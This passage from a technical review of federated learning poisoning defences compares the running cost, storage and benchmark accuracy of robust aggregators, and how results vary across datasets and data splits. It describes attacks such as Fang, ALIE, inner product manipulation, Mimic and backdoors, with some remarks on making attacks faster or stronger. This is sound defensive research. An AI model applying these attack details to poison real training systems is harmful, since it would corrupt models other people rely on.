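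*FL-OA* (2026), which uses an outside auditor to find malicious updates, shows that the speed ranking of schemes depends on which time is measured. It reports separate times for aggregation, auditing, device work and transmission on CIFAR-10, with 30 devices per round. Aggregation takes about as long in every robust scheme as in FedAvg, because the extra work is counted as auditing. FL-OA's auditing is faster than Krum's, but its complete round is slower than that of every other scheme except FL-Auditor, which also outsources auditing.

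Counting rounds avoids differences in hardware but ignores how much work each round contains. In the MNIST experiment of McMahan and colleagues, FedSGD needed 31 times as many rounds as FedAvg, but each FedAvg client made five passes over its data per round, against one under FedSGD. A client selected in every round would therefore have processed only about six times as many images under FedSGD (375,600 against 60,000). Under attack, a run that never reaches the target has no round count, and averaging only the successful runs would make a fragile aggregator look fast.

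### How aggregation cost grows

The amount of computation in aggregation depends mainly on the number of clients $n$ and the number of parameters $d$. The mean adds up $n$ vectors of length $d$, so it takes on the order of $dn$ operations. Each step of centred clipping is also of order $dn$, because it goes through each vector a few times to measure its distance from the centre, shorten it and add it to the total.

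The trimmed mean sorts the clients' values separately for every parameter. Sorting $n$ values takes about $n \log n$ comparisons, so the whole rule is of order $dn \log n$. Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates, and each distance requires a pass over all the parameters:

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \cdot d \;\approx\; \frac{dn^2}{2}.$$

Ranking the distances afterwards adds little, because that step doesn't involve $d$.

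With 100 clients, there are 4,950 pairs of clients, so Krum computes about 8.4 billion coordinate differences per round for a model with 1.7 million parameters. The table gives the corresponding counts for the other rules, using base-2 logarithms for sorting.

| Operations per round, 1.7 million parameters | 50 clients | 100 clients | 200 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (additions) | 0.09 billion | 0.17 billion | 0.34 billion |
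| Trimmed mean (comparisons) | 0.48 billion | 1.1 billion | 2.6 billion |
| Krum (coordinate differences) | 2.1 billion | 8.4 billion | 33.8 billion |

Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly, and every run can use the same set of distances, which keeps Bulyan's running time at order $dn^2$. An implementation that recalculated the distances for every selection would return the same result but take order $dn^3$ time.

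### Why measured times break the pattern

The formulas count operations, and some operations are much faster than others. Krum's distances can come from a single matrix multiplication, because

$$\lVert u_i - u_j\rVert^2 = \lVert u_i\rVert^2 + \lVert u_j\rVert^2 - 2\langle u_i, u_j\rangle.$$

*SpectralKrum* (2025) timed several aggregators on identical hardware and measured only 7.1 milliseconds per round for Krum, while the coordinate-wise and geometric medians were significantly slower. This may be because graphics cards are much better at matrix multiplication than at sorting. Using few clients would also reduce Krum's disadvantage. With ten clients, Krum needs only about 35% more operations than the trimmed mean.

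Encryption changes the pattern again. *PRoVeFL* (2026) runs robust aggregators on encrypted updates, which the servers can't read. Its trimmed mean takes 14 seconds with 50 clients and 161 seconds with 100, or 11.5 times as long, whereas ordinary sorting would take about 2.4 times as long. The paper attributes the increase to the growing number of pairwise comparisons, but the number of pairs only quadruples, so something else must have added time as well. Krum takes more than 100 seconds with 100 clients, while each client's own computation stays at 0.18 seconds in the two-server version.

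RFA approximates the geometric median iteratively, so its running time also depends on the number of steps. Each step takes on the order of $dn$ operations, so 100 steps take far more computation than three. *FedGrad* (2023) averaged server time over 150 rounds on CIFAR-10 and found its own defence about 8.2 times faster than RFA and 1.2 times faster than Krum-based methods, which means RFA took nearly seven times as long as the Krum-based methods. In *BackFed*, by contrast, RFA took 0.39 seconds and Krum 0.44.

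*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) also reports that RFA is slow, and attributes this to computing the geometric median of each parameter coordinate. But RFA computes the geometric median of whole vectors. If the code matches that explanation, the reported time is for the coordinate-wise median, not RFA.

Memory limits can change the calculation being timed. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) compares its rule, RandEigen, with an older one called Filtering, which runs out of GPU memory when $d$ is large. Practical versions of Filtering therefore split the parameters into chunks of at most $C$ and process each chunk separately. Their total running time is of order $ndC^2$, so making the chunks ten times as large increases the time about a hundredfold. RandEigen's running time is of order $nd \log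 d$. The paper reports a speed-up of more than 300 times at about 9,000 dimensions, but speed-ups over Filtering are hard to interpret without the chunk size.

### Fifty times as slow as what?

Zhang and colleagues measured the average per-round overhead of their attacks and defences. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on IID MNIST under FedSGD for 300 rounds. In describing the timing test, they don't name the hardware, and they give the main results as ratios.

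| Method | Reported cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Fang attack | 97 times | normal training without an attack |
| Most robust statistics, including Krum, median, RFA and Bulyan | 15 to 53 times | the mean |
| Auror | 194 times | the mean |
| DnC | 735 times | the mean |
| FoolsGold | 1,634 times | the mean |
| DeepSight | 1,710,000 times | the mean |

DnC needs a lot of computation because it has to find the direction in which the updates vary most. Auror, FoolsGold and DeepSight extract features from the updates to find suspicious clients. DeepSight also runs the clients' models on up to 20,000 random inputs, which is a very different computation from adding vectors.

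These ratios look alarming partly because computing the mean takes so little work. LeNet-5 has about 60,000 parameters, so averaging 50 updates takes about three million additions. If that took a tenth of a millisecond, an aggregator 50 times as slow would need 5 milliseconds, which hardly anyone would notice. Under the same assumption, DeepSight would need 171 seconds per round, or more than 14 hours for the 300 rounds. Readers therefore need the times in seconds to tell which of these ratios matter.

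*BackFed* reports times in seconds, and the differences between aggregators look small. On FEMNIST, the mean takes 0.35 seconds, Krum 0.44 and FoolsGold 0.58. FoolsGold therefore takes 1.7 times as long as the mean, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a factor of 1,634. The median is slightly faster than the mean, at 0.33 seconds.

The two benchmarks probably timed different things. With 30 clients per round, as in *BackFed*'s FEMNIST set-up, Krum needs 14.5 times as many operations as the mean. If its running time followed the same ratio, the 0.09-second difference between them would mean that averaging itself took only about 0.007 seconds. The other 0.34 seconds would be fixed costs that every rule shares, such as loading and unpacking the updates. Including these costs in the timing moves every ratio closer to 1, while excluding them can make a difference that doesn't matter in practice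 look very large.

In a useful comparison, experimenters run every aggregator on the same hardware and software, with the same numbers of clients and parameters. They time local training separately from aggregation and state where the timer starts and stops. They should discard the first few measurements, because the program may still be loading libraries or reserving memory, and then take enough measurements to show the spread. Graphics cards work in the background while the main program continues, so a timer that doesn't wait for them to finish can miss almost all of the computing time.

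### Can the attacker finish in time?

The time an attacker takes to craft an update also matters, because a server need not wait for late updates. Zhang and colleagues measured the longest crafting times for attacks that search for a strong update, such as Fang, Min-Max and Min-Sum. ALIE and inner product manipulation were much faster because they mostly need averages and standard deviations. Gaussian noise and sign flipping need even less computation.

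The figure of 97 for the Fang attack comes from FedSGD, where a client trains on only one batch per round. If the client ran the same search alongside 300 local training steps, as in the FedAvg example of McMahan and colleagues, the search would add only about a third to the client's time.

An attack's reported time also depends on its code. The search tests one shift after another, and with 50 clients, running Krum from scratch means computing 1,225 distances per test. But the honest updates don't change during the search, so if all 24 malicious clients send the same vector, each test needs only the 26 distances from that vector to the honest updates. Sharing the result among the malicious clients also avoids repeating the search 24 times. An attack may therefore be slow in a benchmark because nobody has tried to optimize its code.

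Backdoor attacks can also be slow because some of them train a trigger as well as a model. According to *BackFed*, most backdoor attacks need so much training time and computation that they may miss a time limit set by the server. IBA, for example, trains a generator that makes the triggers and requires malicious clients to continue until the backdoor succeeds often enough on their own data. *BackFed* lets experimenters set a timeout for clients to test whether malicious updates would arrive before the round closes.

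A deadline is only a partial defence, though. It also excludes honest clients with slow devices, whose data may differ from other clients' data, and an attacker that runs fake clients on a powerful server may finish sooner than an honest phone. But attacks that use the current round's honest updates involve a delay that simulations omit, because the attacker must first obtain those updates.

### Storage and the cost of recovery

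Some defences save time by using more storage. At four bytes per number, keeping every client's update for $T$ rounds takes

$$4 \cdot n \cdot d \cdot T \text{ bytes}.$$

In the earlier example, with 100 clients and 1.7 million parameters, storing one round takes 680 megabytes. Khan and colleagues point out that the trimmed mean needs only the current round, FLDetector needs the past few, and FedRecover needs all of them. Storing ten rounds would take 6.8 gigabytes, and storing 2,000 would take 1.36 terabytes.

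*FedRecover* (2022), whose default setting is MNIST with 100 clients, reports using at most 200 gigabytes of extra storage in its experiments. A model with 250,000 parameters would need that much after 2,000 rounds. The stored data lets the server estimate most of the updates it needs to repair a poisoned model, so it rarely has to ask the clients to train again.

FedRecover measures its efficiency by the number of rounds in which clients must compute a real update. The server asks for these in the first $T_w$ rounds, in the last $T_f$ rounds and in every $T_c$-th round in between, so each client takes part in

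$$T_w + T_f + \left\lfloor \frac{T - T_w - T_f}{T_c} \right\rfloor$$

rounds. Unusually large estimates trigger further requests, which the formula leaves out. With the settings that Khan and colleagues used for MNIST ($T = 2{,}000$, $T_w = 20$, $T_c = 10$) and five final rounds, the total is 222, or 11% of full retraining. With their CIFAR-10 settings ($T = 100$, $T_w = 10$, $T_c = 5$), it is 32%. The saving thus depends heavily on the length of training, and neither percentage includes the server's own work.

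A later recovery method, Crab, reduces storage by keeping only selected clients' updates. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), which introduced Crab, reports server memory and client computation separately.

### When the attack starts and stops

An attack's schedule, which is separate from its running time, specifies when the attack begins, how often malicious clients take part and how long training continues after they stop. *BackFed* describes three common schedules for backdoors. In a single-shot attack, malicious clients act in only one round and scale up their updates. In a fixed-frequency attack, a malicious client acts every few rounds. In a multi-shot attack, malicious clients act repeatedly during a longer window.

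*BackFed* first trains its CIFAR-10 model for 2,000 rounds without attackers. When it tests a defence, it adds 300 clean rounds so that the model can adjust to the new aggregator. A multi-shot attack then lasts 300 rounds, and training continues for another 300 without it. Malicious clients act only in rounds when the server randomly selects them. With 10 malicious clients among 100 and 10 selected per round, about a third of the 300 attack rounds would include none of them.

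The following results are for a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the backdoor's lifespan after the multi-shot attack.

| Aggregator | Single-shot ASR | Multi-shot ASR | Rounds above 50% afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.4% | 58.2% | 263 |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% | 6 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% | 20 |
| RFA | 23.3% | 81.0% | 70 |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% | 0 |

The trimmed mean nearly eliminates the single-shot backdoor but fails against the multi-shot attack, while Krum does the opposite. Scaling partly explains this difference, because the enlarged updates are easier to trim but close enough to one another that Krum selects them. The multi-shot attack has almost the same success rate under the mean and the median, but the backdoor lasts 263 rounds under one and 6 under the other.

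*BackFed* trains for only 300 rounds after the attack, so a lifespan of 299, which several stronger attacks reach, means that the backdoor outlasted the experiment. A lifespan of zero can mean that the backdoor disappeared at once or that it never reached 50%. Lifespans also depend on the server's learning rate, because a lower rate makes the backdoor slower to take hold and to fade.

Optimised triggers can have a high success rate even before poisoning starts. IBA's triggers fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any malicious client had poisoned it.

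For untargeted attacks, the equivalent of a lifespan is the number of rounds accuracy takes to return to its clean level. An attack that stops halfway through training may barely affect the final accuracy, even if the model was useless for hundreds of rounds.

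## Do results agree across MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10?

Defences often rank similarly on the three datasets, but the accuracy they lose differs widely. In one set of experiments, the same aggregator under the same attack lost 2 points on MNIST and 32 on CIFAR-10. The datasets explain only part of such gaps, because the network, the number of rounds and the training procedure often change along with the images. Khan and colleagues attribute the gaps to the datasets and call MNIST "intrinsically robust", but even an MNIST model can collapse in a less favourable set-up.

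### What did 50 defence papers test?

MNIST is the most commonly used dataset. Of the 50 defence papers in Khan and colleagues' table, 35 list MNIST, 28 list CIFAR-10 and 17 list Fashion-MNIST. Only nine list all three.

Khan and colleagues write that around 30% of the papers they surveyed used only MNIST, but their table shows only seven such papers, or 14%. The difference probably comes from an earlier version of the survey, *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023), which reported that 30% of the papers based most of their conclusions on MNIST. That 30% included some papers that had also tested other datasets.

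The other choices also tend to favour the defence. About half of the 50 papers used IID data, about 40% used FedSGD, and about 40% tested only simple attacks, such as random noise, label flipping or sign flipping. Only five papers in the table list CIFAR-10, a non-IID split, FedAvg and an optimised attack (the Fang attack or those of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr). Some of the papers are older than these attacks and could not have used them, but that doesn't make their results stronger evidence.

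### Three defences on harder data

In a 2023 paper, Khan and colleagues reran the trimmed mean, FedRecover and FLDetector defences with 20% malicious clients. The table below gives their accuracies for the trimmed mean with FedAvg under the Fang attack. The last column is the model's number of errors under attack divided by its number without an attack.

| Dataset | Without attack | Under attack | Drop | Errors multiplied by |
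|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 96.7% | 2 points | 2.5 |
| FEMNIST | 82% | 65% | 17 points | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 50% | 32 points | 2.8 |

Their 2025 paper reports an accuracy loss of less than 1% on MNIST and up to 50% on CIFAR-10 for what seems to be the same experiment. These figures don't fit the accuracies above. The paper also mentions a fall from 98% to 96% on MNIST, and the 50% for CIFAR-10 may be the remaining accuracy rather than the loss.

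The attack did less practical harm on MNIST, where the model stayed useful, but it multiplied the error rate there by almost as much as on CIFAR-10 and by more than on FEMNIST. Clean accuracy doesn't predict the damage, since FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 both start at 82% but lose very different amounts.

FedRecover, which repairs a model after an attack, also did better on the simpler datasets. On MNIST, the attack lowered accuracy from 92% to 80% and FedRecover raised it to 91%, recovering 92% of the lost accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 64% and FedRecover raised it to 72.7%, recovering 78% of the lost accuracy. The repaired model remained 11 points below its clean accuracy on FEMNIST and 19 points below on CIFAR-10.

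Poisoning doesn't explain all of the CIFAR-10 shortfall. When Khan and colleagues ran FedRecover without any attack, it reached 61% on CIFAR-10, against 66% for ordinary training, because its estimates of the clients' updates are imperfect. The server also requested real updates in fewer rounds on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST (about 32 against more than 220).

The paper tested FLDetector on harder tasks by adding small perturbations to the images or labels, but this test left out CIFAR-10. The detector caught every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without flagging any honest ones. On FEMNIST it flagged no clients. The paper concludes that detection gets worse as tasks become more complex. Yet its own attack designed to evade FLDetector escaped detection more often on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, so a dataset that is easy to defend against one attack may not be against another.

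### Why would it help an attacker if honest updates differ?

Khan and colleagues suggest that honest updates lie farther apart on complex and uneven data, which makes a malicious update harder to detect. Theoretical work on robust aggregation starts from the same concern. According to *Fixing by Mixing*, a malicious client is hard to distinguish from an honest outlier when clients' data differ.

Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, show where the spread comes from. If a client has enough images of each class, its gradient is roughly a weighted average of one gradient per class:

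$$\nabla L_i \approx \sum_c p_i^c \, \mu^c,$$

where $p_i^c$ is the share of class $c$ in client $i$'s data and $\mu^c$ is the average gradient for images of that class. The difference between two clients is then

$$\nabla L_i - \nabla L_j \approx \sum_c (p_i^c - p_j^c)\, \mu^c.$$

If two clients have the same mix of classes, their gradients differ only by sampling noise. If one has only cats and the other only trucks, their gradients differ by the full distance between the cat gradient and the truck gradient. The spread therefore depends on how unevenly the experimenter divides the images and on how much the gradients differ between classes, which varies with the dataset, the network and the stage of training.

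Some attacks benefit directly when honest updates vary more. Min-Max scales its shift to the distances between honest updates, so it can shift twice as far if those distances double. *Exploit Gradient Skewness* (2025) cites a proof that inner product manipulation can turn the aggregate against the honest average once honest gradients vary enough, although the proof covers only the median, the trimmed mean and Krum.

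In the Mimic attack, every malicious client copies the update of one honest client, so an aggregator that receives only the updates can't tell the copies from the original. This does little damage on IID data, but on uneven data it makes the model learn too much from the copied client's classes. With four malicious clients out of 17 and plain averaging, the copied update makes up 5/17 (29%) of the average, instead of the 8% it would make up among the 13 honest clients alone.

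Erbani and colleagues also measured the spread, which makes it possible to test the explanation. They trained on all three datasets with 17 clients, the same three Dirichlet splits, five attacks and four robust aggregators. They define gradient dissimilarity as the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean:

$$G = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla L_i - \nabla L \rVert^2,$$

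where $H$ is the set of honest clients. The table gives their results with four malicious clients (24%), averaged over the attacks, the aggregators, three seeds and the whole of training. The mildest split has a Dirichlet parameter of 3 and the most uneven one 0.3.

| Dataset | Accuracy, parameter 3 | Accuracy, parameter 0.3 | Dissimilarity, parameter 3 | Dissimilarity, parameter 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
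| MNIST | 92.9% | 84.6% | 0.3 | 7.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 74.0% | 60.3% | 4.2 | 13.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 2.5 | 9.1 |

Within each dataset, the more uneven split increases the dissimilarity between honest gradients and lowers accuracy, which is consistent with dissimilarity causing the loss. But dissimilarity doesn't explain the differences in accuracy between datasets. Honest gradients differ most on Fashion-MNIST, but accuracy is lowest on CIFAR-10. MNIST with the more uneven split has nearly three times the dissimilarity of CIFAR-10 with the milder split, and still reaches a much higher accuracy.

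Dissimilarity is a rough measure for comparing datasets. It is a squared distance, so it grows when all gradients get longer, even if poisoned gradients are no harder to tell apart from honest ones. Dividing it by the squared length of the mean honest gradient would make the comparison fairer.

Erbani and colleagues' method, WoLA, offers a more direct test because it reduces the spread without changing the images, the attack or the aggregator. Each client $i$ multiplies the loss on an image of class $c$ by $q^c / p_i^c$, where $p_i^c$ is the share of class $c$ in its own data and $q^c$ is the share in a target mix common to all clients. A client with few cats therefore gives each cat more weight, and all clients train as if they had the same mix of classes.

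With the uneven split and four malicious clients, WoLA reduced dissimilarity on CIFAR-10 from 9.1 to 1.2 and raised accuracy from 36.7% to 54.0%. On MNIST, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 93.0%, about the same as with the milder split and no WoLA. Dissimilarity between clients seems to cause much of the damage on uneven data, though the reweighting might also help somewhat without an attack. Accuracy on MNIST is still 39 points higher than on CIFAR-10 after WoLA, so most of the gap between them must have other causes, including that CIFAR-10 is harder to learn.

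### Rankings agree better than accuracies

Someone choosing a defence mainly needs to know whether the best one on MNIST is also the best on CIFAR-10. Erbani and colleagues compared several additions to the robust aggregators, including bucketing, nearest neighbour mixing and FoundationFL, which adds copies of the update that lies farthest from the extremes. These are the accuracies with four malicious clients and the uneven split:

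| Addition | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoLA | 93.0% | 76.3% | 54.0% |
| Nearest neighbour mixing | 91.5% | 74.0% | 48.7% |
| Bucketing | 89.6% | 67.4% | 37.5% |
| None | 84.6% | 60.3% | 36.7% |
| FoundationFL | 50.4% | 41.7% | 18.2% |

Leaving WoLA aside, the same method almost always came first on all three datasets. Nearest neighbour mixing led in all 12 combinations of split and number of attackers on CIFAR-10, and in 11 of them on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In the remaining case, with eight malicious clients and the uneven split, FoundationFL led on both by less than the variation between runs.

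MNIST is less useful when conditions are mild. With two malicious clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 3, nearest neighbour mixing raised accuracy from 69.4% to 71.7% on CIFAR-10, but only from 93.6% to 93.7% on MNIST, which could easily be chance. Someone who tested only on MNIST under these conditions could reasonably conclude that mixing makes no difference.

Under harsh conditions, the models were close to useless on all three datasets. With eight malicious clients out of 17 and the uneven split, the robust aggregators without additions averaged 17.3% accuracy on MNIST, 16.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 12.0% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell the most on MNIST because it started highest there.

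### Is it the dataset or the set-up?

One comparison in the experiments by Khan and colleagues comes close to changing only the dataset. Their FedRecover runs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST used the same network, number of clients, batch size and type of split, and both ran for 2,000 rounds of FedSGD. Apart from the images, the main difference was the learning rate, which was ten times as high on MNIST.

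In these runs, the attack reduced accuracy by 12 points on MNIST and 11.2 on Fashion-MNIST. An appendix to the 2023 paper reports slightly different accuracies, which would put the losses at 16 and 10 points. In both cases, accuracy fell at least as much on MNIST as on Fashion-MNIST, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that MNIST is inherently robust.

Accuracy on MNIST fell by 2 points in one set-up and by at least 12 in another. The table compares these two results with one that Khan and colleagues quote from the original FedRecover paper.

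| MNIST under the Fang attack | Procedure | Rounds | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FedRecover paper | FedSGD | 2,000 | 96% | 81% |
| Khan and colleagues | FedSGD | 2,000 | 92% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | FedAvg | 50 | 98.7% | 96.7% |

They attribute the difference to FedAvg giving the attacker less time. This is plausible, but these runs can't show it because the number of rounds, the number of local steps and the tuning all changed together. If time is the cause, the damage under FedSGD should be small at first and grow with every few hundred rounds, and a FedAvg run that continued for 2,000 rounds should also get worse. Accuracy curves for runs with and without the attack would settle this.

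A faster training procedure isn't always safer. In Zhang and colleagues' MNIST experiments, ALIE did more damage with several local steps per round than under FedSGD, even though fewer of the clients were malicious.

The learning rate alone can change the results on a dataset. On Fashion-MNIST without an attack, accuracy reached 75.2% after 2,000 rounds of FedSGD at a rate of 0.003. In another experiment by Khan and colleagues, also without an attack, it reached about 85% after only 500 rounds at a rate of 0.1. The model in the longer run was probably still undertrained, so its accuracy under attack partly reflects slow learning.

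Other papers change different things along with the images. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) uses a three-layer fully connected network on MNIST and a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. These networks suit their tasks, but a difference in results could come from the network as easily as from the images.

*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) reports consistent trends on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it uses a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The easier images therefore have the more uneven split, which could hide a real difference between the datasets. The results are encouraging for the paper's defence, which did well under both sets of conditions, but they don't show that the two datasets behave alike.

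### How much does the split matter?

How the data is split among clients can change the result as much as the dataset does. Apart from the Dirichlet split, the most common artificial split comes from the Fang attack paper. It divides the clients into ten groups, one for each class. An image of class $l$ goes to group $l$ with probability $q$ and to each of the other nine groups with probability $(1-q)/9$. It then goes to a random client in that group. With $q = 0.1$ the split is IID, and with $q = 0.9$ about 90% of a client's images show one class.

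Khan and colleagues found that the Fang split gives all clients about the same number of images, while the Dirichlet split gives some clients many more than others. Clients in the same Fang group also have the same mix of classes, so every honest client has several others like it. Khan and colleagues argue that Dirichlet splits resemble real federated data more closely and are harder to defend.

Their evidence comes from Fashion-MNIST runs with the trimmed mean and FedAvg, and the upper part of the table below gives the accuracies. The lower part shows the poisoned model before any repair in their FedRecover experiments, which used FedSGD for 500 rounds. The second column puts the two types of split on one scale. It gives the chance that two random images from the same client show the same class, calculated from the definitions of the splits.

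| Split and parameter | Chance of same class | Without attack | Under Fang attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FedAvg** | | | | |
| Fang, 0.1 | 10% | 89% | 84% | 5 points |
| Dirichlet, 0.5 | 25% | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| Dirichlet, 0.1 | 55% | 86% | 59% | 27 points |
| Fang, 0.9 | 81% | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| **FedSGD** | | | | |
| Fang, 0.3 | 14% | 85.2% | 78.7% | 6.5 points |
| Dirichlet, 0.7 | 21% | 84.7% | 77.3% | 7.4 points |
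| Dirichlet, 0.3 | 33% | 85.0% | 73.7% | 11.3 points |
| Fang, 0.7 | 50% | 85.2% | 61.1% | 24.1 points |
| Fang, 1.0 | 100% | 84.6% | 35.8% | 48.8 points |

With FedAvg, the Dirichlet split looks harder than the Fang split. As the Dirichlet split becomes more uneven, accuracy under attack falls from 80% to 59%, while accuracy without an attack falls by only 2 points. With the Fang split, accuracy under attack falls from 84% to 75%, and more than half of that fall also occurs without an attack.

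With FedSGD, the type of split seems to matter much less than how concentrated the classes are. The drop rises steadily with the chance of drawing the same class twice. The two largest drops occur with the Fang split, so the Dirichlet split is not harder in general. The attack did more than twice as much damage with a Fang parameter of 0.7 as with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3, although a paper might describe both as "moderately non-IID".

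In the FedSGD runs, clean accuracy is also a poor indicator of the effect of an uneven split. It stays near 85% throughout, while accuracy under attack ranges from 79% to 36%.

In the three mildest cases, FedRecover's repaired model was slightly less accurate than the poisoned one, for instance 71.7% against 73.7% with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3. FedRecover helped only when the attack had seriously reduced accuracy, as with a Fang parameter of 0.7, where it raised accuracy from 61.1% to 72.6%.

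The difference between attacks also depends on how evenly the data is split among clients. With FedAvg and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack lowered accuracy to 51% and the Fang attack lowered it to 59%. The two were closer on more even data. Attacks designed for IID data may look weak on uneven data simply because nobody adjusted their strength.

*Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*, a 2025 paper, recalibrated ALIE and inner product manipulation to the larger variance of non-IID updates. The recalibrated attacks often did more damage than Min-Max and Min-Sum. In a workshop version of the paper, the attacker also had more leeway on non-IID data across several kinds of split. Comparing IID and non-IID results without recalibrating the attacks may therefore underestimate the split's effect.

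### Are harder datasets always easier to poison?

Khan and colleagues link the damage to task complexity, which they judge mostly by clean accuracy. Research on data poisoning outside federated learning suggests that the damage depends more specifically on how well the classes separate.

*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) varied the distance between classes and the share of wrong labels in synthetic data that was otherwise generated in the same way. Groups of examples were easier to poison when the classes were closer together or more labels were wrong. This is good evidence that a dataset's difficulty can itself affect how easy it is to poison.

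Real datasets follow the pattern less strictly. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) compared binary classification tasks. The tasks of telling the digit 1 from 7 and 6 from 9 were harder to poison than the others, including telling 4 from 9. MNIST's resistance to poisoning therefore depends on which digits are compared. The census dataset Adult was also hard to poison, although models made many errors on it without an attack, so low clean accuracy doesn't always mean a model is vulnerable.

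Fashion-MNIST provides another exception. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) trained a generator to produce harmful training examples. Poisoning 40% of the training data raised the error on MNIST from 2.5% to more than 12%. On Fashion-MNIST, the error without poisoning was higher, at 4.75%, but the attack had less effect.

These attackers altered the training data of a single model, and some of the models were linear, so the results may not carry over to malicious updates. But they show that clean accuracy is a poor measure of vulnerability.

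### What does Fashion-MNIST add to MNIST?

Fashion-MNIST leaves more room for improvement than MNIST, so it can reveal differences that don't show up on MNIST. In the mild setting where nearest neighbour mixing gained 0.1 points on MNIST, Erbani and colleagues measured a gain of 1.3 points on Fashion-MNIST. Fashion-MNIST also had the largest spread between honest gradients in most of their settings, which makes it a good test for aggregators that filter outliers.

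Fashion-MNIST is less valuable as independent confirmation of MNIST results because its images have the same format and defences tend to succeed or fail on the two datasets together. FLDetector was perfect on both. When Khan and colleagues switched to FedAvg, FedRecover also repaired the model completely on both, although retraining with the same number of real updates worked just as well. In Erbani's experiments, the leading addition differed between datasets in only one case, where the same addition led on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but a different one led on CIFAR-10.

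If a paper has room for only two of the three datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are a better pair than MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. *FedSCAM (Federated Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Clustered Aggregation and Modulation)* (2026) uses this pair because the two datasets differ in difficulty and visual structure and many earlier papers report results on them. It also uses the same three Dirichlet parameters on both. MNIST is still useful for finding bugs and for comparing a new implementation with older results.

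### A design that changes one factor at a time

To find out how much the dataset matters, experimenters need to keep everything else as similar as possible, and they can get quite close with these three.

1. **Give the images the same format.** A two-pixel border brings the greyscale images to 32 × 32, and copying the grey channel three times matches CIFAR-10's colour channels. One network, with the same number of parameters, can then train on all three.
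2. **Use the same division.** Every class in all three datasets has at least 5,000 training images. Keeping exactly 5,000 per class makes it possible to assign the same number of images of each class to each client on every dataset.
3. **Tune by the same rule.** A single learning rate could suit one dataset and handicap another. It is fairer to try the same list of rates on each dataset, without attackers, and to keep the one that does best on validation data.
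4. **Record accuracy throughout training.** Experimenters can then compare the datasets after equal numbers of rounds and also once accuracy without an attack has levelled off.

Researchers would start from one reference set-up, such as Fashion-MNIST with a small convolutional network, FedAvg and a Dirichlet split with parameter 0.5. They would then change the dataset, network, training procedure and split one at a time, returning to the reference set-up before each change. With three datasets and two options for each of the other factors, this takes six configurations. Running each with and without an attack and with five seeds makes 60 runs for one aggregator and one attack. The ByzFL library of González and colleagues keeps the number of clients, the split, the attack, the aggregator and the training settings in a single configuration file, so most of these changes would take one line,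 and readers could check that nothing else had changed.

Such a design misses interactions between factors, and the effect of the split clearly depends on the dataset. In Erbani's runs with four malicious clients, moving from the milder to the more uneven split led to a loss of 8 points on MNIST, 14 on Fashion-MNIST and 24 on CIFAR-10. An experimenter who varied the split only on MNIST would seriously underestimate its effect on CIFAR-10. Testing every combination of the four factors would take 24 configurations and 240 runs. As a compromise, testing both splits on all three datasets and varying the network and the procedure only once each would take eight configurations and 80 runs.

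## What have large common benchmarks found?

Papers that propose an aggregator usually each use their own set-up to compare it with older ones, so their results are hard to combine. A common benchmark runs many attacks against many aggregators with the same code, clients and data. Two such benchmarks, from 2023 and 2025, use MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not Fashion-MNIST. Their results conflict on basic questions, such as whether Krum is better than no defence. Differences in attacks, settings and code explain much of the conflict, but not all of it.

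### An early comparison of eight aggregators

Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, tested eight robust aggregators with 20 clients, five of them malicious. All 20 took part in every round. They trained a two-layer network on MNIST and a small transformer on CIFAR-10, with an IID split and a very uneven Dirichlet split (parameter 0.1) that left some clients with no images of some classes. They ran FedSGD for 6,000 rounds and FedAvg, with 50 local steps per round, for 600.

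The attacks were Gaussian noise, sign flipping, label flipping, ALIE and inner product manipulation (IPM) at two strengths. In IPM, every malicious client sends $-\varepsilon$ times the honest mean $\bar{u}$, so plain averaging returns

$$\left(1 - \frac{f(1+\varepsilon)}{n}\right)\bar{u}.$$

With five malicious clients out of 20, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ gives $0.625\,\bar{u}$, which slows training down but keeps its direction. With $\varepsilon = 100$, the result is $-24.25\,\bar{u}$, and the model collapses. The weak version does little to the mean, but a lot to the rules that should protect against attacks. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 under FedSGD:

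| Aggregator | IID, no attack | IID, weak IPM | Non-IID, no attack | Non-IID, weak IPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 82.4% | 81.2% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.1% | 51.3% | 81.0% | 10.0% |
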